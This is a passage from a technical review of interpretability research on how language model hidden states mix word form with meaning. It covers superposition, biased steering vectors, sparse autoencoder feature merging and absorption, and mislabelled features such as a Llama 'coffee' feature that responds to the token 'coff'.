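Overlap can also come simply from lack of room. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and models seem to represent many more properties than that. The usual name for this is superposition. Prieto and colleagues define it as a set of directions in which each overlaps with at least one other, while some decoder can still recover every property almost perfectly. If $d_i$ is the direction of property $i$, with length 1, and $f_i$ its strength, a plain dot product gives

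$$d_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (d_i\cdot d_j)\, f_j$$

The sum on the right is interference from everything else that is active. A model can suppress small amounts of it with a threshold, such as ReLU with a negative constant, but a researcher who takes the dot product gets all of the interference.

If $u$ and $w$ in the coffee example had a dot product of 0.3, "castle" would score 0.6 along $u$ even with perfectly balanced word lists. Reading along $u - 0.3w$ instead would bring that score to zero, since this vector is at right angles to $w$. The correction is easy with two directions, but when the other directions together span the whole space, no nonzero vector is at right angles to all of them, so some interference remains.

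Most pairs of directions overlap very little: two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this weakened earlier evidence that models keep unrelated concepts apart. Researchers had relied on the near-right angles between those concepts, but random directions are also nearly at right angles. A small cosine between a spelling direction and a meaning direction is therefore what chance would produce, and only a large one is very informative.

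### Unbalanced examples and what averaging leaves behind

The castle error came from word lists, and the same thing happens in real models. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built two sets of examples of the same size for ten concepts, one with a natural mix of topics and one deliberately skewed so that about 90% of the texts came from a single topic. They made each steering vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from the concept's own average. With the skewed examples, the vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic had evidently caused the drop. The imbalance was in topic, not spelling, but the subtraction treats both the same way.

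Few example sets are as lopsided as that, but most are unbalanced in some way. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words and answer format among the things that commonly differ between examples and counterexamples. Word length can also differ, and Li and colleagues had to filter it out before countries and capitals lined up. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that steering an image generator towards "necktie" also adds facial hair, because neckties and beards both appear almost exclusively on men in the photographs used to compute the vectors. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes large cosines between such vectors to correlations of this kind in the data. A large cosine between two concept vectors may therefore reflect the examples more than the model.

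Balancing also works only for properties that someone thought to balance. Suppose each word has, besides $u$ and $w$, its own component of length 1 in some unrelated direction. Averaged over $n$ words, these components leave a vector of length about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four words and 0.1 for a hundred.

Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite kind of remainder, with meaning still present in lists chosen for spelling. In their main experiment, they gave five open models lists of four words from one category, such as birds, and measured how the last word's hidden state differed from its state when the word appeared alone. They then fitted a single matrix to predict this change from the average of the four words' embeddings. In most layers, the matrix captured over 80% of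 what could be predicted on new lists without knowing the word order. The directions it stretched most often corresponded to differences in meaning, such as food versus tools.

Another test used 25 sets of words that had only their first letter in common, one for every letter except x. Given these lists, the models raised the probability of other words with the same first letter. Even here, a matrix fitted to categories of meaning usually predicted the change in hidden states better than a rotation fitted to the letter lists. In some models it did about as well as an unrestricted matrix fitted to those lists.

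Lepori and colleagues think that four words are too few to average out the meanings, so the models keep strengthening whatever meaning is left. This explanation is plausible and fits the arithmetic above, but it isn't yet established. They didn't measure the leftover meaning directly, a rotation is a weak baseline because it can't strengthen some directions more than others, and the matrix may have picked up something about letters from the category lists.

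### Dictionaries that merge properties

Sparse autoencoders can create entanglement of their own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an autoencoder with too few features to represent each property separately will mix correlated properties, because a mixture reconstructs the hidden states more accurately than either property alone.

One of their toy cases shows why, with words added here for illustration. Let $f_1$ be a direction for the string "coff" and $f_2$ one for the drink, at right angles to each other. "Coffin" contains only $f_1$ and "coffee" contains both. Say that 10% of hidden states are like "coffin", 30% are like "coffee" and the rest are empty, and that the autoencoder has a single feature with direction $l$ of length 1, which it uses for both reading and writing. It rebuilds a state $a$ as $(l\cdot a)\,l$, with squared error

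$$\|a\|^2 - (l\cdot a)^2$$

With $l = f_1$, a pure spelling feature, the average error is 0.30. The best choice, roughly $0.76 f_1 + 0.65 f_2$, reduces the error to 0.05. That feature activates at 1.41 on "coffee" and 0.76 on "coffin", so a label based only on its strongest activations would be "coffee".

Adding features to an autoencoder reduces merging but worsens absorption, in which a specific feature switches off a more general one. Chanin and colleagues estimated merging in real autoencoders by adding 64 features, continuing the training, and measuring how far the old features shifted along the new ones. For Gemma-2-2B, merging fell steeply as the number of features rose from 128 to 65,536, but it never reached zero.

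### Suffixes and suggestive sounds

The definition compares words that differ in one property while the other stays fixed, so all four rows of the table must contain words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses the term "causally separable" for concepts that can occur in every combination. Coffee and the letter c qualify easily, but some pairs of form and meaning don't.

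A suffix that carries meaning is a hard case. The letters "ness" can be separated from abstractness, since "harness" contains them but names a concrete object. The suffix "-ness" mostly can't, because adding it to "kind" turns the word into the name of a quality. Almost no words have the suffix without the meaning, so there is little to compare. It seems most sensible to treat the suffix and its grammatical meaning as a single property, and to call a direction entangled if it responds to "harness" as it does to "kindness". Braun makes a similar allowance for sentiment and toxicity, since toxic text is usually negative, and Nicolson and colleagues make one for blue and the sky.

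Apart from such endings, form and meaning are only loosely tied. Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019), in *Meaning to Form*, measured how much easier the sounds of a word $W$ become to predict once its meaning $V$ is known:

$$I(W;V) = H(W) - H(W \mid V)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The gain was small but statistically significant in 87 of 106 languages. In English, Dutch and German, it remained when the analysis used only words without affixes and controlled for grammatical class. It comes partly from clusters such as "gl-", which begins "glimmer", "glisten" and "glow". The comparison still works for this cluster, because "shine" is about light but doesn't start with "gl-", while "glue" starts with "gl-" but isn't about light. If a direction for light scores "glue" above "paste", the obvious conclusion is that the direction has picked up the letters.

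The line between form and meaning is less obvious if the sound itself suggests light to people. Zhao (2026), in *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, asked three language models to rate thousands of invented words in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "brev" and "brov". The ratings linked i with small, bright and fast things, and o with large, dark and heavy ones. Across all letter pairs, English readers chose the word the models favoured 65.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who heard the words also agreed with the models, including native speakers of Japanese and Arabic. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, found similar associations in models that process audio. Zhao studied the models' answers, not their hidden states, so whether a direction for size carries these associations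 is untested.

If a size direction responded to a word's spelling, whether that counted as entanglement would depend on the word. A direction that scored "big" below "large" because "big" contains an i would be entangled for anyone interested in the dictionary sense. "Brev" and "brov" have no dictionary sense, so whether a higher score for "brov" is an error depends on whether the researcher wants "size" to include what a sound suggests.

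## How much of a hidden state follows the word and how much the meaning

A word's hidden state depends on which word it is and on what the word means in its sentence. Researchers' numbers for these two influences differ because some researchers measure how well analogies line up, others how similar two uses of a word are, and others how far the hidden state moves when one letter changes.

### Word length and capital cities

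Li and colleagues found that word length prevented the directions from countries to their capitals from being parallel in Gemma-2-2B. For many pairs of related words, they subtracted one word's first-layer hidden state from the other's. These differences varied most along an axis that mainly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. Some of the other unwanted axes had no clear interpretation.

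They removed all of these axes with linear discriminant analysis. This method looks for directions $w$ that make the ratio

$$\frac{w^\top S_{\text{between}}\,w}{w^\top S_{\text{within}}\,w}$$

as large as possible. Here $S_{\text{between}}$ describes how the average difference vector varies from one relation to another (country to capital, say, or singular to plural), and $S_{\text{within}}$ describes how the vectors vary among pairs with the same relation. Length varies a lot among country-capital pairs without helping to identify the relation, so the method discards it.

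But the projection is fitted to pairs already labelled by relation. Gemma-2-2B's hidden states have over 2,000 dimensions, so a fit to a limited number of pairs can find directions that make each group look tight partly by chance. Li and colleagues don't describe testing the projection on pairs left out of the fit. The missing test doesn't affect their correlation between the main axis and length, which doesn't depend on the projection. The clearer parallels after the projection show that some subspace separates these particular relations, but they are weak evidence that the same subspace would line up new pairs, or that length was the main thing obscuring the parallels.

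### Heads that copy words and heads that copy tokens

A filter built from attention heads instead of analogies would avoid this problem. Each attention layer contains several heads. A head assigns weights to the positions in the text so far, reads certain information from the positions with the most weight, and adds it to the current hidden state. If some heads copy meanings and others copy exact tokens, their parameters indicate where each kind of information is in a hidden state.

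Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, searched four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters for heads that copy one token at a time and heads that copy whole words. They gave each model a string of random tokens followed by a word or name several tokens long, such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing"), and then repeated the string as far as "w". Token-copying heads should help the model predict "w", while word-copying heads should also make "ax" more likely one step later.

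To test each head, they replaced the first copy of the string with unrelated tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They then restored the output the head had produced on the intact text, at the position just before "w". The head's concept score is the resulting rise in the probability of "ax". For its token score, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the rise in the probability of the first one.

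The two scores picked out mostly different heads. Concept heads were mostly in the early-middle layers and attended to the last token of a word, where models tend to gather information about the whole word. Token heads attended to the next token to be copied and were more common in late layers. When Feucht, Todd and colleagues disabled the token heads in Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, it could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate. Disabling the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. The split was less clear in Pythia and weaker for single-token words.

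Feucht and colleagues used these heads to build two filters for Llama-2-7B, which they call the concept lens and the token lens. Each head has a matrix $V$ that compresses a hidden state into a short vector and a matrix $O$ that expands this vector back to full size, so the product $OV$ determines what the head can copy. The concept lens is the sum of these products over the set $C$ of the 80 heads with the highest concept scores:

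$$L_{\text{concept}} = \sum_{h \in C} O_h V_h$$

The token lens is the same sum over the 80 best token heads. Multiplying a hidden state by a lens keeps what the lens's heads would copy and shrinks the rest.

To test the lenses on capitals, Feucht and colleagues placed each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took the hidden state $x$ at the word's last token. They then computed

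$$L x_{\text{Athens}} - L x_{\text{Greece}} + L x_{\text{China}}$$

and counted the answer as right if "Beijing" was the nearest of all the words in that task. With raw hidden states, this nearest-neighbour accuracy was 47%, and with the concept lens it was 80%. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself did when prompted with five worked examples.

The concept lens worked best for relations of meaning, such as "uncle" to "aunt", and the token lens for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Both lenses could turn a singular noun into a plural, but only the token lens could turn the verb "search" into "searches", presumably because the ending marks agreement and adds little meaning. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens did better than a plain sum over all heads. These endings change spelling and meaning together, which may be why separating the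 two didn't help.

This is better evidence than the projection in Gemma, because the heads were chosen using a copying test that didn't involve the analogies. The separation is still incomplete, since both lenses use all 4,096 dimensions to some degree, although keeping only the 256 strongest gave equally good results. The rise from 47% to 80% measures how much other information interferes with a search for the nearest meaning, not how much of the hidden state is spelling.

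### The same word or the same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*. They tested whether models represent two senses of one word, such as "bank" for money and "bank" of a river, more similarly than two different words with the same meaning. Their sentences came from a collection in which people had marked the dictionary sense of each word. They chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses and tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

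They measured neurons and not hidden states. The part of a layer that works on each position separately contains thousands of neurons, each producing one number (GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 3,072 per layer). Ait Hou and Hwa recorded these numbers at the target word's last token and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of sentences. The pairs shared both word and meaning, only the word, only the meaning, or neither. From the average similarity $S$ of each group they calculated a lexical contribution ratio:

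$$R = \frac{S_{\text{word only}} - S_{\text{meaning only}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}}$$

If sharing a word adds $F$ to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds $M$, and the two effects add up, then $R = (F-M)/(F+M)$. The word's share of the combined effect is then $(1+R)/2$. The ratio $R$ is 0 when word and meaning matter equally and 1 when only the word matters.

In all nine models, sharing only the word produced more similarity than sharing only the meaning. In the largest, Llama-2-70B, the averages were 0.117 and 0.076, for a ratio of 0.45, so the word accounted for nearly three quarters of the combined effect. That share is rough because the two effects may not add exactly. Ait Hou and Hwa report that they departed from additivity by less than 0.04 in every model, but if this is on the same scale as the similarities, it could be almost as large as the 70B model's gap of 0.041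 between the two averages.

The ratio was highest in the first layer and generally lower in later layers, but it didn't fall steadily. The table shows the ratio for five of the models. BERT and ELECTRA process a whole sentence at once, while the other three process it from left to right.

| Model | First layer | Near the middle | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
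| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

In Llama-2-13B, the ratio fell to 0.26 by layer 10 and then rose again, and in ELECTRA it more than doubled between the middle and the end of the model.

High values in the first layer are unsurprising, because two uses of "bank" start with the same embedding and have had little processing to separate them. The ratio for the embeddings alone was between 0.71 and 0.89. Only the first layer exceeded the embedding's ratio, only in models that read left to right, and mostly by 0.03 or less. By GPT-2's second layer, the ratio was lower than the embedding's. These results fit an account in which word identity comes in with the embedding and later layers dilute it without removing it. That account is simpler than Ait Hou and Hwa's conclusion that the layers amplify the effect of the word beyond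 what the embedding supplies.

Left-to-right reading probably adds to the effect. In "the bank of the river", nothing before "bank" indicates which sense applies, so a left-to-right model can't separate the senses at that word. BERT can use "river", and its ratio had fallen further than GPT-2's by the last layer.

Another objection is that dictionary synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, which would make the influence of meaning look weaker than it is. Ait Hou and Hwa addressed this with a version of the ratio that uses no synonyms, and it changed similarly across the layers.

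The exact values also depend on which words are tested. On Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.98 in the first layer to 0.57 in the last, compared with 0.74 and 0.29 in the main data. The final value is nearly twice as high as in the main data, though Ait Hou and Hwa call the results a close match. The main data are 62% verbs, and nouns showed stronger word effects there too, which may explain part of the difference.

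### Neurons and features that ignore the sense

To find where a word's two senses separate, Ait Hou and Hwa compared each neuron's average activity for one sense with its average for the other, and divided the difference by the spread within each sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if this ratio was above 2, and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was also fairly active. In most layers, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective for a typical word.

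They then trained probes on equal-sized groups of GPT-2's neurons. The probes identified the sense with 91.1% accuracy from selective neurons, 68.9% from random ones and 41.9% from blind ones. They identified the word with around 85% accuracy from every group. So almost any set of neurons is enough to identify the word, but a small minority encodes its sense most clearly.

Part of the gap between 91.1% and 41.9% arises because the neurons were grouped by how well they separated the senses. The gap was smaller in a different test with 20 ambiguous nouns and larger groups of neurons, where the selective neurons reached 89.8%, all neurons together 88.3% and the blind ones 83.6%. A neuron that barely distinguishes two senses can still contribute, because a probe can add up many slight differences.

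Interventions supported the same conclusion. GPT-2 assigned more probability to words that fit the correct sense 73% of the time. This rate fell by 8 percentage points when Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the selective neurons' activity with its average, and by less than 1 point when they did the same to blind neurons. In models of up to 345 million parameters, disabling selective neurons changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as disabling the comparison groups, but at 12 to 13 billion parameters it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. Ait Hou and Hwa also used the selective neurons to make knowledge edits slightly more precise.

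Some sparse autoencoder features blend two senses of a word, even though sparse autoencoders are meant to split mixed activity into single concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa counted a feature as blending two senses if it was active for both at about the same strength. Among the features active on an ambiguous word, 18 to 32% met this criterion in GPT-2, depending on the layer, and 19 to 36% in a small Pythia model. Increasing the number of features from 32,000 to 128,000 made little difference.

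One of these features, number 5132 in GPT-2's layer 8, has the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It was active on 47.5% of all inputs and responded about equally to both senses of 232 of the 407 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". The label is clearly wrong. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes word form, but that doesn't follow, because a feature that responds to both "foot" and "church" can't identify the word, and the 232 words share no obvious spelling pattern. The feature might track something more general, such as position in a sentence or how common a word is.

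The same caution applies to the 18 to 36%, because a feature for nouns or for news reports could respond equally to both senses of "bank" without encoding the word itself. The range is best read as an upper limit on the share of these features that follow a particular word. To find the actual share, a researcher would also have to check that each feature responds less to synonyms and to unrelated words.

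### Removing the directions that identify words

If word identity occupies a few directions, removing them should make the meaning easier to detect. For each of 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average neuron activity for the word's synonyms from the average for the word itself. This cancels much of the shared meaning and leaves what is specific to the word. They then found the directions along which these differences varied most and removed 10, 20 or 50 of them.

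| | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: ratio | Pythia-1B: gap | Pythia-1B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 20 directions | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 directions | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

The gap is the similarity between hidden states that share only the word minus the similarity between those that share only the meaning. Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the total, cut the ratio of the two similarities by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in Pythia-1B. The paper's main text gives these percentages for the gap, but the gap fell further, by about 60% and 66%. After 50 directions were removed, the hidden states of two words with the same meaning were more similar than those of one word used with two meanings.

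The paper describes this change incorrectly. It reports that same-word similarity rose slightly and same-meaning similarity dropped, which would have widened the gap. The totals add up only if same-word similarity fell and same-meaning similarity rose, which is also what should happen if the removed directions carry word identity.

With the signs corrected, the result suggests that much of the word's influence on similarity lies in about 50 directions that can be removed. A good deal of information about the word would probably survive their removal, because the probes could identify the word from any group of neurons, including random ones. A few strong directions can dominate a similarity score while weaker copies of the same information are spread throughout the layer.

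### Changing one letter

A misspelling usually doesn't change what a word means to a human reader. If hidden states mainly represented meaning, swapping one character should hardly change them, as long as the rest of the sentence makes the word clear. *Semantics or spelling?* (2024) tested several popular models and found their hidden states highly sensitive to a single swap. The fewer tokens the correctly spelled word had, the more its hidden state changed.

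That pattern suggests the tokenizer is the cause. A wrong letter usually breaks a one-token word into several unfamiliar pieces, so the model can't use the embedding it learned for the word. If the word was already split into pieces, some of them may stay the same.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this disturbance. At the same rate of corruption, changing characters altered the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words. In nine models that turn sentences into vectors for comparison, they found that the quality $q$ of the comparisons decayed roughly as

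$$\frac{q(\varepsilon)}{q(0)} = e^{-k\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of words deleted or characters changed. For deleted words, $k$ was between 1.41 and 1.57 in every model. For changed characters, it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. Deleting 10% of the words therefore preserves about 86% of the quality, while changing 10% of the characters preserves only 42 to 57%.

These rates aren't directly comparable, because changing 10% of the characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. By the same formula, deleting 41% of the words would preserve about 54%. By this rough estimate, misspelling a word damages these models' representations about as much as deleting it. Tao and colleagues found that a model reading single characters, which has no tokens to break, was much less affected by misspellings. They also found that the damage doesn't depend on tokens alone, because deleting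 a content word moved the representation more than a misspelling that disturbed the tokens equally.

So the swap test mainly measures how well a model recognizes a word from pieces it has rarely or never seen together, not how much of a hidden state is spelling. Models can do this to some extent. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when a model reads ordinary text one character at a time, its early layers combine the characters of each word into a representation of the whole word. With normal tokens, the embedding supplies most of this representation at once. In either case, the model has to identify the word before it can determine its sense, which helps explain why the early layers follow the word so closely.

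### Nouns, verbs and the word itself

Similarity scores don't say how much of a hidden state's variation comes from the word. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, estimated this by splitting the variation into parts. They used words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. For each word $i$ in each class $c$, they averaged the hidden states over many sentences and divided the average into

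$$M_{ic} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{ic}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is what "walk" has in common across its uses, $\beta_c$ is what verbs have in common, and $\gamma_{ic}$ is whatever is specific to "walk" as a verb. Because an average over a few sentences is noisy, they estimated the size of each part from two halves of the data and kept only what appeared in both.

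They applied this to six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using 78 words that can be nouns or verbs and 49 nouns that can be subjects or objects. In the last layer, the word accounted for 19 to 38% of the variation in a token's hidden state, the grammatical class for 1 to 3%, and the specific combination of the two for 2 to 8%. The remaining 56 to 72% varied with the sentence. In both model families, the word's share was smaller in larger models. For nouns and verbs in Pythia, it fell from 22% in the smallest model to 19% in the largest.

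None of these shares is purely form or purely meaning. The word's share includes its spelling and identity, but also any meaning that "walk" has both as a noun and as a verb, so the 19 to 38% is an upper estimate of how much variation comes from word identity in these small models. Grammatical class is not the same as meaning, and the sentence's share includes everything from the topic to the preceding word.

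Removing the direction that separates nouns from verbs left over 99% of the word part intact, so the two were nearly at right angles. But for nouns and verbs, 11 to 24% of the combination lay within the space spanned by the word and class parts, at least three times what chance would produce.

This part also contained grammatical information. Houghton and colleagues removed the shared noun-verb direction and trained probes to distinguish a word's noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest model of each family, the probes were still right 90% and 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So a single "verb" direction misses part of how the model represents "walk" as a verb, and probably fits some words better than others. The combination was almost absent at the embedding and grew with depth, as the model drew on more of the sentence. The hidden state of the preceding token predicted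 little of it, which suggests that the layers build most of it at the word itself.

### Ambiguous words from layer to layer

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found that two senses of a word move apart less steadily as a model processes them than the falling ratio in the 2×2 study might suggest. They compared the hidden states of words such as "bank" and "mouse" in sentences with different senses, using three models that read left to right. The table gives the typical cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) for words with unrelated senses.

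| Sentences | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two senses, GPT-2 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Two senses, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Two senses, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Same words reordered, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then drew closer, but the next-word predictions that Scott and colleagues read from each layer kept diverging through the last layer.

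These two trends are compatible because cosine similarity depends on the whole vector, while a prediction can depend on a small part of it. Suppose two hidden states share a component that makes up 99% of their squared length, and the remaining 1% points one way for the first sense and the opposite way for the second. Their cosine is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$, which is nearly identical, but a direction along the small component separates them perfectly. For the same reason, word identity can dominate the average neuron while a probe on the whole layer still predicts the sense well.

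Scott and colleagues then swapped the ambiguous word's hidden state between sentences. In late layers, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words matched the sentence the state came from, compared with 23 to 41% in early layers and 56 to 79% in middle layers. They take this as evidence that the late states still carry the sense. The late result is partly unavoidable, because little computation remains between a late hidden state and the prediction at that position. The middle-layer result is more informative, because many layers still had to process the swapped state.

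The sentences raise a more serious problem. One pair used in all three models was "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". These are identical up to and including "pen", so a left-to-right model must have the same hidden state for "pen" in both. In another pair, "The bank of the river was muddy", "bank" comes before any hint of a river. Distances for such pairs therefore reflect any differences in the earlier words, not the difference in sense.

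The last row of the table was meant to rule out word order as the cause of the separation. It compares the same word in sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", where its sense stays the same. These distances are much smaller, so word order alone can't explain the separation, but they too are largest in the middle layers. Subtracting them from the Llama figures for two senses leaves about 0.37, 0.32 and 0.29, which decline throughout instead of peaking in the middle. At least in Llama, then, part of the peak seems to come from hidden states growing less alike in general. Ait Hou and Hwa also found that similarity in neurons was lowest in the middle layers for all four kinds of pair, including pairs with the same word and meaning. Scott and colleagues argue against this explanation, citing other work in which unrelated tokens were most alike in the middle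 layers of such models.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a region at middle depth where representations are poor for both surface form and meaning, just where Scott and colleagues found the senses best separated. A general drop in similarity might also explain this apparent contradiction. If all hidden states become less alike there, two texts that share words or meaning will seem less related, and two uses of "bank" will seem to have separated. Rizwan and colleagues also found that shared words influenced the representations at every depth, even in models trained to judge similarity of meaning. Choosing a later layer can weaken the word's influence on a concept vector, but none of these studies found a layer where that influence disappears.

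## Features labelled as concepts that respond to letter strings

### "References to coffee"

Llama 3.1 8B has a feature with the automatic label "references to coffee" that also responds to coffins. It is number 30028 in layer 29, near the end of the network's layers, which run from 0 to 31. Ronge and colleagues ran the model on a short text about coffee shops and coffins, and the feature was active on the token "coff" in both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". It was inactive when they tried a passage about a barista, espresso beans, roasted Arabica and the ritual of coffee.

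The feature did not activate even on the word "coffee", because the tokenizer keeps that word whole in ordinary text and the token "coff" never appears. This passage contradicts the paper's main text, which describes the feature as also active on "coffee" and related terms. The table compares the cases.

| Text | About coffee? | Contains the token "coff"? | Feature active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "coffeeshop" | yes | yes | yes |
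| "coffin" | no | yes | yes |
| "coffee" | yes | no | no |
| "espresso" | yes | no | no |

So the feature responds to one item in the tokenizer's vocabulary, not to the letters c-o-f-f, which "coffee" also contains. On this evidence, the feature is mislabelled rather than entangled, and "the token coff" would be a better label.

Ronge and colleagues gave the model the opening "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the". Without steering, it continued with "coffin into the grave". When they steered the feature with a coefficient of −20, it wrote "casket into the ground". The scene and the object stayed the same, but the word for the object changed.

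The paper describes this push in two ways. In one, the coefficient multiplies the feature's current activation. In the other, it multiplies the feature's direction, and the result is added to the hidden state whether or not the feature is active. The second description fits the results better, because the funeral prompt doesn't contain the token "coff", so the feature's activation would be zero and multiplying it would change nothing. A coefficient of −20 therefore moves the hidden state a long way in the opposite direction rather than just switching the feature off.

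With the feature amplified, the model still wrote about margaritas after "My favorite drink is" at coefficients of 1, 2 and 5. At 10, 20 and 30 it wrote fluently about coffee, and at 50 the text broke into repeated fragments. The fluent text doesn't show that the direction represents the drink, because once the model has written "coffee", it will stay on the subject without further help. Someone who had tried only this prompt would probably have accepted the label anyway.

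Only two layers come between layer 29 and the unembedding, so a direction there can change the scores of particular next tokens almost directly. If this direction raises the scores of tokens that begin with "coff", pushing it up after "My favorite drink is" would produce "coffee", and pushing it down in the funeral prompt would remove "coffin". The fragments at 50, which include "ins" and "Coffe", fit this explanation. If it is right, the feature concerns the next token and reveals little about how the middle layers represent coffee or coffins.

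The funeral result is also a single continuation, sampled with a fixed random seed. "Casket" was probably a close second choice, so any small disturbance might have changed the word. Pushing the model by the same amount in random directions would show whether the change depends on this particular direction. Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources to study a representative sample. Their few examples, from one set of autoencoders for one model, are enough to establish that such features exist but not to estimate how common they are.

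### Morocco, exposure and a better coffee feature

The late-layer explanation doesn't work for the paper's second example, which comes from layer 18. The feature's label is "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", but the feature was active on the token "mor" generally, including in "morsel" and "morals". With a coefficient of 10, the model named Morocco instead of Algeria as a country in North Africa, as the label would suggest. With a coefficient of 15, its continuation of "My day starts" changed from "with a cup of coffee" to "in the morning", followed by a "morning routine", and did not mention Morocco.

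The activation on "morsel" is better evidence than the second steering result, because "in the morning" is such a natural continuation of "My day starts" that many unrelated steering interventions might produce it.

Another feature in layer 18 responds to the whole word "exposure". Its label is "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it was also active when "exposure" referred to a camera setting. The baseline model wrote that a photographer can change the "exposure" of an image. With a coefficient of −10, it wrote about changing the "way a picture looks", keeping the subject but avoiding the word, as in the coffin example. A third feature, labelled as about drinks, was active after "cup of" even when the next word was "poison", but not on "coffee" by itself.

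The same layer also contains feature 9463, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". The label mostly fits. Ronge and colleagues wrote sixteen sentences in four groups, ranging from quantum physics to cappuccino, and the feature's activation rose from each group to the next. It also responded to German and Japanese translations of the barista passage, so it can't depend only on English spelling. However, it missed some coffee terms, such as "ristretto" and "crema", and it seems to have responded to parts of "Covfefe" and of a nonsense string containing "coffee".

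A feature's label doesn't show how well the feature steers the model. Three features in different layers are all labelled "references to coffee". With a steering coefficient of 5, the one in layer 19 produced sensible text about coffee, the one in layer 6 produced broken strings of the word "coffee", and the one in layer 29 left the original mention of a margarita in the text.

### Why automatic labelling misses the coffin

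The language model o4-mini labelled these Llama features. A label based on example texts can be wrong when the word that would distinguish two interpretations is rare. Suppose 5% of the snippets that activate a feature mention coffins and the rest mention coffee. A labelling model given ten random snippets will receive none that mention coffins 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$), and one given 40 will receive none 13% of the time. Choosing only the snippets with the strongest activations can make coffins even rarer.

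Scoring the label is unlikely to catch the mistake, because "references to coffee" would correctly describe 95% of the active snippets in this example, and inactive snippets chosen at random seldom mention coffee. The most informative texts for feature 30028 are the many sentences that contain "coffee" but don't activate it, and these are missing when the labelling model is given only active texts.

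A description of a feature can fit a sample of inputs much better than it fits the full range. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to describe a feature that covered tokens beginning with b. Their rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55.

Automatic labels sometimes reflect the letter string a feature responds to. Ronge and colleagues list more than 150 Llama features with "coffee" in their labels, and one of them, in layer 1, is labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". Presumably both words appeared in the feature's example texts.

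### How a word feature absorbs a letter

A label can also name a word correctly but omit the letter information in the feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using first letters, because the right answer is easy to check for every token. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2B example words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and took the hidden state at the new word's token. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the autoencoder feature whose reading direction was closest to the probe's.

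In layer 3, feature 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on the token " short", although the probe detected the S and the model could correctly output the word's first letter. Feature 1085 was active on that token instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, so "short" would be an accurate label for it.

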